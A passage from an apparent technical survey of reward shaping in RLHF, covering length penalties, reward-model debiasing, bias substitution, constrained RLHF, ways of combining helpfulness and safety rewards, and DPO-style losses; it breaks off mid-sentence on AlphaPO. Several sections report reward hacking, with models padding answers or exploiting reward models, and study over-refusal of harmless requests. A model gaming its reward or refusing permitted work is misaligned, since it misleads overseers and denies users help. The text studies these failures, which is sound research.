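| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
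| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the reward model. The judges were language models that may prefer long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on length did and a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

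*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a less favourable result for length. During training that rewarded only longer answers, the score from a separate gold reward model did not rise steadily. Singhal and colleagues' formula includes a target length, which may explain part of the difference.

The preference data only slightly favoured long answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this tendency. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72.

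Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop answers from getting longer. A length penalty kept the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Balancing the preference data, so that the preferred answer was equally often the shorter one, worked much better on Stack. Answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model was right only 53% of the time after the same change.

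### A charge for every token, or only beyond a limit

The simplest length penalty subtracts αL from the reward, where L is the number of tokens and α is a constant. Under the tilting formula, this multiplies an answer's weight by exp(−αL/β). With α at 0.004 and β at 0.1, every 100 extra tokens divide the weight by about 55. Under ideal training, the penalty therefore has the same effect as keeping the original reward and using a reference model in which long answers are rarer by the same factor.

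Suppose someone asks how to renew a passport. A curt answer names the form, a complete one lists every step, and a padded one adds general travel advice. The table compares a penalty of 0.004 per token with a penalty of max(0, (L − 400)/400), where L is the answer's length in tokens. The second penalty is zero up to 400 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | After the linear penalty | After the penalty beyond 400 |
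|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 40 | 2.2 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Complete | 300 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Padded | 700 | 3.4 | 0.60 | 2.65 |

The linear penalty stops the padded answer from ranking first, but it puts the curt answer there instead. The penalty that applies only beyond 400 tokens ranks the complete answer first. A linear penalty could also do this, but only if α is between 0.001 and about 0.003, and that range differs from prompt to prompt.

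A length limit doesn't penalize padding an answer from 40 tokens to 390, and it applies a penalty of 1.25 to a 900-token answer even if the question needs one that long.

The size of the penalty relative to the main reward also matters. The formula in the example comes from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely. A judge there awards up to 3 points, and the penalty for a turn of 1,600 tokens is also 3 points. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents on games and other tasks, keeps the penalty small relative to the main reward. The penalty rises from 0 at half the maximum length to 1 at the maximum, while success scores 10 and failure scores −10. A shorter success can therefore score higher than a longer one, but a short failure can't score higher than a long success.

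The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) makes length a pass-or-fail condition. An answer scores 1 if it meets the requirements for format, length and diversity, and 0 if it misses any of them. High quality therefore can't make up for excess length, but an answer that misses the length requirement by one token scores the same as one that fails every requirement.

If a length penalty also applies to failed attempts, the model can raise its reward by giving up sooner. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) avoids this by penalising only successful attempts. The penalty on each turn starts at 2,000 tokens, approaches 0.1 near 5,000 and can reach 0.2 beyond that.

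### Removing length from the score

A developer can instead remove the effect of length from the reward model. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues did this in *ODIN* (2024), with a reward model that outputs two numbers, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices, as in ordinary reward modelling. An extra term in the loss separates the two:

|corr(quality score, L)| − corr(length score, L)

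Minimising this term pushes the first correlation towards 0 and the second towards 1. Another term keeps the weights that produce the two scores at right angles to each other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

On test comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so a score can be almost uncorrelated with length overall and still be higher for the longer answer in most of these cases.

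"ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" tests a linear length penalty and its own method, ODIN, on Vicuna-7B, trained with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. At equal answer length, the penalty led to higher win scores than the ordinary reward model, and ODIN led to higher scores still, although the paper includes fewer experiments with the penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. ODIN probably did better because a linear penalty can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length, and the relationship changes during training.

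Later work corrects existing reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in the model's internal representation that tracks length, then removes that direction. The table shows how often five reward models chose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem before and after this change.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
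|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Of the five models, only DeBERTa favoured long solutions. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose, so a length penalty would have made their errors worse. Removing the length direction helped these four but lowered DeBERTa's average accuracy from about 67% to slightly below chance, so the direction must also have carried some information about which solution was correct.

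Another recent method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, adjusts rewards within each group of answers during GRPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which proposes the method, reports that standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The new method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Answers grew longer early in training and shrank later. At least for this model, large gains on a chat benchmark therefore don't require longer answers.

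### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting one bias often shifts the problem to another unwanted trait. The paper compares an ideally trained model before and after a correction, checking whether true quality rose and whether any other unwanted trait changed. It calls the result bias substitution if another unwanted trait changed and true quality did not improve, and overcorrection if quality fell and no other unwanted trait changed.

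Their main theorem says that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell these outcomes from a successful correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A simplified version shows why. Suppose quality q, length ℓ and confidence c are jointly normal among the reference model's answers, and the reward is q + aℓ + bc, with a above 0. Under the tilting formula, removing the term aℓ changes the trained model's averages by

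confidence: −a · Cov(c, ℓ) / β

quality: −a · Cov(q, ℓ) / β

If longer answers from the reference model tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident. If those longer answers also tend to be better, removing the reward lowers the quality of the trained model's answers.

| Among the reference model's answers | Length unrelated to confidence | Length related to confidence |
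|---|---|---|
| Longer ones are worse | Successful correction | Better quality, but confidence changes too |
| Longer ones are better | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The proof changes only the reference model and holds the test answers, reward model, correction and true quality fixed. Every test score stays the same, but the trained model can end up in any of the four cells. This argument applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference model, as they do in standard reward-model benchmarks. A developer who tests on the reference model's own answers could estimate the two covariances, though the estimates become unreliable when training moves the model far from the reference model.

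According to a second theorem, measuring the trained models' quality and their other unwanted traits is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes.

To demonstrate substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

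| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm.

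The evidence that the reward model drove the rise in confidence is weaker. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, so a length penalty would remove some of them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. Training on the penalty alone would help separate the two causes. The strongest penalty was also severe, since cutting 34 tokens added 2.7 points to the reward. A milder one might do less damage.

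Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not change significantly in this experiment, although a length penalty could plausibly encourage it because sycophantic responses can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

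They also retested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's score varies with answer length and subtracts that trend from the score. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and for three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before. When the corrected scores were used to pick the best of several samples, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

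Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers use the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. They recommend repeating this with at least two unrelated reference models and reporting how the correction changed the scale of the reward. The test covers only the traits that a developer thinks to measure. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

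### Limits on each reward

A penalty's weight is hard to choose because the right value changes as the model improves. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead set a target for each reward and let training adjust the weights. Their most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to the reference model while holding every average reward at its target:

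minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every reward i

Each reward has a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which training updates by

new μᵢ = μᵢ + η · (θᵢ − E[rᵢ])

where η is a step size. Suppose the target is 0.48. At an average reward of 0.40, the multiplier rises and training puts more weight on that reward. At 0.52 it falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down. The controller that adjusts β to reach a target KL divergence works in much the same way.

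The targets should be the points beyond which a higher reward no longer indicates a better answer. To find them, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches that of a human reply. The other checks whether the two replies share an intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six other measures of wording and variety.

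They trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and saw quality rise and then fall. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value of one depends on the other, so they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and took its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint targets worked better than targets chosen for each reward separately, and moving them 10% up or down made the final model worse.

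The constrained method beat PPO with fixed weights, even though PPO had ten trial runs to find good weights. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards under a constraint that they not exceed the targets did worse, probably because the multipliers and rewards oscillated.

These limits apply to average rewards, so they protect less than a cap on each answer. In the earlier four-answer example, the flawed answer has a probability of about 21% when the average proxy reward is held at 2, compared with 4% when each answer's reward is capped at 2.

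Finding the targets took ten training runs of eight to ten hours each on one A100 GPU, before the final run. To save time, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the targets during a single run of about 20 hours. The search keeps three pairs of targets, trains the model to reach each pair, measures quality there, and replaces the worst pair with a new one on the far side of the other two. It produced strong results, but good pairs were fairly easy to find in this small problem, and one search settled on a pair that was only locally best.

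Both procedures also need repeated measurements of true quality. These were easy to obtain here because a program calculated them, but ordinary RLHF would require people or a trusted judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the constrained method to a learned reward model and finds the target by comparing that model's scores with those of a gold model, which a developer who had one could train on directly.

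## How should several rewards be shaped before they are combined?

Adding raw scores lets a high helpfulness score offset a low harmlessness score. Transforming each score first, with a curve that is steep at low scores and flattens at high ones, can prevent this. The main risk is over-refusal, where the model turns down requests it should answer because the penalty for harm is too steep.

### Why a plain sum lets helpfulness pay for harm

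Wang and colleagues, who proposed LSC, compare two answers on two traits, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first answer has a 90% chance of being good on each trait, meaning that a person would prefer it to a reference answer. The second has a 45% chance on one trait and a 99% chance on the other. Someone who wants both traits should prefer the first answer, because the second is more likely than not to fail on one of them.

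Under the Bradley-Terry model, a centred score is the logarithm of the odds of being good. The first answer scores 2.20 on each trait, and the second scores −0.20 and 4.60. Both answers have a raw sum of 4.39, so no choice of KL coefficient can make the reward favour one over the other.

LSC adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With β at 1, the tilting formula multiplies the first answer's reference probability by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second's by 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, before rescaling. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 1.8.

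The raw sum can even rank an answer that is almost certainly harmful above a balanced one. If an answer has a 1% chance of being harmless and a 99.99% chance of being helpful, its raw scores add up to 4.62, compared with 4.39 for the balanced answer. LSC favors the balanced answer by 81 to 1. The raw sum fails here because odds have no upper limit, so high enough odds of being helpful can outweigh any risk of harm. LSC uses probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so with β at 1 it never multiplies an answer's weight by more than the answer's chance of being harmless.

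The curve has to come before the addition. Once two answers have the same total, any function of that total leaves them tied.

The choice of curve matters too. The sum of PAR rewards is the expected number of traits on which an answer is good, so an answer that is certain to be helpful and certain to be harmful scores 1, the same as an answer with a 50% chance of being good on each trait. Under LSC, the penalty for the first answer has no limit. A developer who needs answers to be both helpful and harmless therefore has a reason to choose LSC that doesn't arise with a single reward.

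### The sum as a logical AND

The derivation follows the one for a single reward. If the goal is to produce answers that are good on both traits, the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both. If the two judgements are independent, that probability is the product of the separate ones, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(good on both | y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

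The independence assumption is only that, for a given prompt and answer, knowing that a person found the answer helpful does not help predict whether that person found it harmless. Helpful answers can still be more harmful on average.

The LSC sum can fail when the traits are not independent. Suppose half of the judges read an answer about picking locks closely, notice that the instructions would work, and call it helpful but harmful. The other half skim it and call it unhelpful but harmless. The answer then has a 50% chance of being judged helpful and a 50% chance of being judged harmless, but no judge thinks it is both. The LSC sum effectively multiplies these chances, giving the answer a factor of 0.25. It therefore ranks this answer above one with independent 40% chances, whose factor is 0.16, even though 16% of judges would find that second answer both helpful and harmless.

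Overlapping rewards cause a different error. If a developer adds a third reward for thoroughness, and judges always give the same verdict on thoroughness as on helpfulness, the sum counts helpfulness twice. An answer with a 60% chance of being harmless and a 90% chance of being helpful then gets a factor of 0.49, while an answer with chances of 90% and 65% gets 0.38. If helpfulness were counted once, the second answer would score higher, at 0.585 to 0.54.

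The conclusion from the original example holds under any such dependence. If the separate chances are p and q, the chance of being good on both lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. That gives 80% to 90% for the balanced answer and 44% to 45% for the other, so the balanced answer is always at least about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both. The independence assumption matters most for middling scores, like those of the lock-picking answer.

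### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

Wang and colleagues tested the sum with the reward models and language model from their single-reward experiments. They trained only on prompts from the helpfulness set because earlier researchers, faced with tension between the two goals, had to use more of these than harmlessness prompts.

The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried several weights and reported the best, which for RLHF were 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. The LSC sum had no weights, but its reference values also affected the balance between the two rewards. A lower reference makes a reward saturate sooner, so more of the model's incentive comes from the other reward. They set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores and the harmlessness reference at the median.

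They trained with 14 KL coefficients for the LSC sum, from 0.014 to 0.106, and nine for the best raw sum, from 0.073 to 0.195. An answer counted as a win if T5-XXL, the larger reward model used as judge, scored it above the starting model's median on both traits. The LSC sum had a higher win rate at every level of drift. The gap was largest at high drift, where the raw sum's win rate fell because of reward hacking.

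Best-of-N sampling tests the AND effect more cleanly because it involves no training. Applying an increasing function to each reward can change which answer is chosen when there are two rewards, though not when there is only one, because it changes how much of one trait makes up for a lack of the other. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 191 answers per prompt, and the LSC sum again did better. The answers it chose tended to have similar scores on the two traits, while the raw sum often chose answers with one high score and one low one.

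Combining raw rewards also made reward hacking worse than with a single reward. The model pushed its harmlessness scores very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score up.

These results depend on a definition of winning that matches the goal of the LSC sum. A user who would accept slightly more risk for a much more useful answer might see a smaller benefit. The judge may also share some of the reward models' errors, as in the single-reward experiments.

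### A steeper line below a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how people value a good such as bread. More is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, and the first loaf is worth an enormous amount to someone who is starving. Their Inada transformation applies a similar idea to a reward r with threshold t:

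IRT(r) = b · (r − t) if r ≤ t

IRT(r) = [(r − t + 1)^(1−g) − 1] / (1 − g) if r > t

The slope b sets the penalty for scores below the threshold t, and g sets how quickly the curve flattens above it. The upper part is a straight line at g = 0 and becomes log(r − t + 1) at g = 1. The chosen settings, used only for harmlessness, were b = 2, t = 0 and g = 1. They turn a harmlessness score of −2 into −4 and a score of 1 into 0.69.

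In the earlier example, one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 1 for each. Their raw totals tie at 2. After the transformation the totals are 0 and 1.69, so the safer answer wins. But if the first answer scored 6 for helpfulness, its transformed total would be 2 and it would win. With these settings, helpfulness can still offset harm, but it takes twice as much helpfulness as before.

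The threshold is also zero for every prompt. Wang and colleagues tested a similarly fixed reference, and it made the log-sigmoid do worse than the raw reward.

A 2026 version of the paper by Maura-Rivero and colleagues tests the parts of the transformation separately. They trained Gemma 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.2. They then used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to compare each trained model with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. The win rates exclude ties.

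| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 below zero, logarithm above | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above zero only | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Slope 2 below zero only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Slope 3 below zero only | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| A constant added (three runs) | 0.47 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.67 |

The judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties, so the full transformation won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%.

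The last row shows how noisy these results are. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimum, so those runs should have tied with the baseline, at about 0.5. The full transformation's harmlessness win rate of 0.75 is outside the range of those runs, which is some evidence that it made the model more harmless than the plain sum did. Its helpfulness win rate of 0.52 is compatible with no change.

The design can't show which part of the curve helped. Slope 2 alone gave nearly the same average win rate as the full transformation. Slope 3 alone made the model less harmless than the baseline, although a steeper penalty should make it more harmless. The logarithm alone made the model dodge questions, which is also surprising because the logarithm weakens the incentive for extra harmlessness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also picked their settings from 24 combinations, and testing the same trained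 model on new prompts can't correct for a lucky training run.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of giving harmlessness more weight, because no run simply doubled the weight on harmlessness, which would have penalised scores below zero just as much. The plain sum was also a weak baseline. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum replied with pleasantries and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

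### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Before either of these methods, Meta avoided the trade-off by using one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardised it before subtracting the KL penalty.

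Helpfulness can't offset harm when the switch excludes it from the reward, but the switch has two flaws. On a risky prompt, a careful, useful answer gets no more reward than a flat refusal with the same safety score. On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05, because the first reward is based on safety and the second on helpfulness.

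The 0.15 threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe. On a prompt without a tag, the missed answers would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone.

### Moving weight to the unfinished objective

A fixed weight can also waste training on an objective that the model has nearly mastered. GRPO makes this worse if the developer standardises the rewards separately before adding them, as GDPO does. Dividing by the standard deviation restores small remaining differences to full size, as it does with a saturated PAR reward.

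In August 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a different group from the one behind LSC, proposed SA-MRPO to correct this. Their method multiplies each objective's weight by

(1 − s)^m

where s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and m controls the strength of the effect. If format compliance averages 0.95 and correctness 0.40, m = 0.75 gives correctness about 6.4 times the weight of format. Constrained RLHF also changes the weights during training, but it needs a target for each reward.

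SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME24, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11.5% to 16.5%. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, while answers grew from 333 to 459 tokens. On programming problems, the share of tests passed rose on three of four benchmarks, but the share of programs with errors also rose on three. All these results come from single training runs.

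Another comparison used two or three runs per method. SA-MRPO reached 49.9%, and SAW, which also adjusts weights, reached 47.4% with answers of almost the same length. The standard deviations between runs were about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. GDPO reached only 42.6%, but its answers were much shorter.

Noisy rewards can distort the weighting. The researchers tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of answers, which made length look less mastered than it was. Corrupting 10% of the rewards hardly changed accuracy. At 30%, accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points under SA-MRPO and by 5.9 under GDPO, which uses fixed weights. Training had originally raised accuracy by about 10 to 12 points in these runs. The test didn't cover falsely high scores, which would make an objective look finished and cause training to neglect it.

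The method would be risky if one of the rewards were for safety, which the experiments didn't include. Suppose 99% of answers in a batch are safe, and one group of four contains a single unsafe answer that is also unusually helpful. Its standardised advantage is −1.73 for safety and, say, +1 for helpfulness. With equal fixed weights, the total is −0.73 and training discourages the answer. Under the method, with m at 0.75 and an average helpfulness of 0.5, the safety weight falls to 0.03 and the helpfulness weight to 0.59, so the total is about +0.54 and training encourages the answer. LSC saturates for each answer separately, so it still penalises the unsafe answer however safe the others are.

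### Over-refusal

A steep safety penalty encourages the model to refuse whenever the reward model might mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a process. A good answer has a 90% chance of being helpful, but the reward model gives it only a 30% chance of being harmless because it contains the word "kill". A refusal has a 20% chance of being helpful and a 95% chance of being harmless. With β at 1, the LSC sum gives the answer a factor of 0.27 and the refusal 0.19, so it favours the answer. Doubling the harmlessness term squares its probability, which changes the factors to 0.08 for the answer and 0.18 for the refusal, so the sum now favours the refusal.

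An average helpfulness score may not reveal that a model is refusing more harmless requests. As Meta added safety data to *Llama 2*, the average score stayed level while these false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

One remedy is to penalise false refusals directly. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, subtracts such a penalty from a weighted sum of rewards. In early experiments with similar weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final method gives safety a much larger weight, so avoiding the false-refusal penalty can't make up for a safety failure.

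Using different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts avoids some of this conflict. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a better balance between safety and refusal with separate rewards than with one preference reward for every prompt. For harmless prompts, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a minimum when combining scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, so that a very safe but useless answer can't earn a high reward. Both methods depend on sorting the prompts correctly, which is hardest for requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

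For GPT-5, OpenAI judges the safety of the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation makes the reward zero however helpful the answer is. A curt refusal might get 0.1 and a refusal with useful, safe alternatives 0.6, so the reward encourages the model to help as far as it safely can. In borderline cases, extra helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety. For example, an answer with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.5 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

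In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But the two models also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores.

Another option is to keep the rewards separate. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning and its final answer differently, so that it can think through a risky request before giving a safe reply. Applying one combined reward to every token was not enough to teach both behaviours.

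Some over-refusal has little to do with the reward's shape. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on harmless, ambiguous and harmful requests together. Enlarging the model being trained from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, cut over-refusals by 49%. The larger model's pass rate for refusing harmful requests was also 3.1% lower.

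## Does the shape matter when no reward model is trained?

The shape still matters, because methods that skip the reward model have a reward curve built into their loss function. A badly chosen curve can make the trained model clearly worse. Among reasonable curves, the differences are small once developers tune each method separately.

Direct alignment methods train the language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model and usually without generating new answers. The best known is DPO, which performed well alongside PAR in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

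### The reward inside the policy

DPO uses the tilting formula in reverse. It takes the current policy π and asks which reward would make that policy the ideal result of training. Rearranging the formula gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term is DPO's implicit reward, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls the policy's induced reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

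The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. As *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) sets out, putting the implicit reward into that formula gives the loss that Rafailov and colleagues introduced:

loss = −log σ(β · h), where h = log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, and h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of w over l. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l. Then h is log 4, about 1.4, and the policy implies that 53% of people would prefer w. For that figure to reach 90%, h would have to be about 22, so training would have to multiply the odds of w over l by about 3.5 billion.

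### A pair on which everyone agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the training objective in terms of preference probabilities:

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates y, the comparison answer y′ comes from a fixed source, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of p, the probability that y is preferred to y′. If Ψ is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), then Ψ(p) equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley-Terry model. The objective is then ordinary RLHF on the raw reward, and DPO has the same optimum.

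If Ψ is the identity, Ψ(p) = p, the result is IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), and the reward is an answer's average chance of beating a comparison answer. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines this reward with comparison answers from the reference model, so it is the same quantity that PAR estimates. Using the logarithm as Ψ, with one fixed comparison answer, would give LSC. Choosing Ψ therefore again means choosing between the raw reward, PAR and LSC.

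Suppose everyone prefers A to B. The logit of 1 is infinite, so DPO's loss keeps falling as h rises, and the ideal policy never gives B, whatever the value of β. Under IPO, the rewards stay finite. If the comparison answers are A and B in equal numbers, and an answer ties with itself, A's average chance of winning is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The tilting formula then raises the log-odds of A by 0.5/β. This is the target in IPO's loss,

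(h − 1/(2β))²

which is zero when h reaches the target and rises again if h goes past it. The table applies both objectives to this pair with β at 0.1.

| People who prefer A | DPO multiplies the odds of A by | IPO multiplies the odds of A by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 9 × 10^19 | 134 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

The last row matters most in practice, because a pair with only one label looks unanimous even if half of all people would have disagreed. A separate reward model reduces this problem, since one network has to fit many pairs and rarely puts very large gaps between their scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says that DPO can end up giving the same answer every time partly because it loses this regularisation.

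IPO's reward can't exceed 1, so the earlier limit on drift applies, and the ideally trained model's KL divergence is at most 1/β. DPO has no such limit, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason DPO can overoptimise, since its unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the penalty.

Because of this limit, IPO may fail to correct a reference model that favours the wrong answer, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. IPO adds only a fixed amount to the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model is 3,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one, a perfectly trained IPO model with β at 0.1 is still 20 times as likely to give it.

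The original evidence for IPO is also limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that it beat DPO on "some illustrative examples". The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the test as a synthetic bandit experiment, in which a learner chooses among a few fixed options. This experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about how IPO performs on language models.

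### When preferred answers become less likely

Both losses depend only on h, so training can lower them while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this point about IPO. The method it proposes is different from PAR.

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%. Raising the preferred answer to 20% and leaving the rejected one at 10% gives an h of 0.7. Lowering the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1% gives an h of 3.9, so DPO's loss is lower in the second case. In that case, the total probability of all other answers rises from 80% to about 95%, although the pair contains no information about them.

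Researchers call this fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that it usually happens during training, when the rejected answer's probability drops quickly and lowers the preferred answer's probability too. This is harmless if the answers that become more likely are just as good, such as paraphrases of the preferred one, but it can do great harm if they are bad.

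Two answers to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other. For a single pair and very small updates, Gupta and colleagues prove that the preferred answer's probability doesn't fall if

r′(π_w) / r′(π_l) ≥ ⟨∇π_w, ∇π_l⟩ / ‖∇π_w‖²

The left side compares how steeply the reward rises with the probability of each answer. The right side measures how far an update to one answer moves the other. The shape of the reward therefore affects whether displacement happens.

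A logarithmic reward encourages displacement because it is steepest for unlikely answers. Raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 0.41 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 0.08. The same difference in probability between two answers therefore produces a larger difference in reward when both are unlikely.

### AlphaPO's adjustable curve

AlphaPO starts from SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a direct method with no reference model. SimPO's reward is (β/|y|) · log π(y), where |y| is the number of tokens, and its loss requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. AlphaPO adds a parameter, α, that bends this reward:

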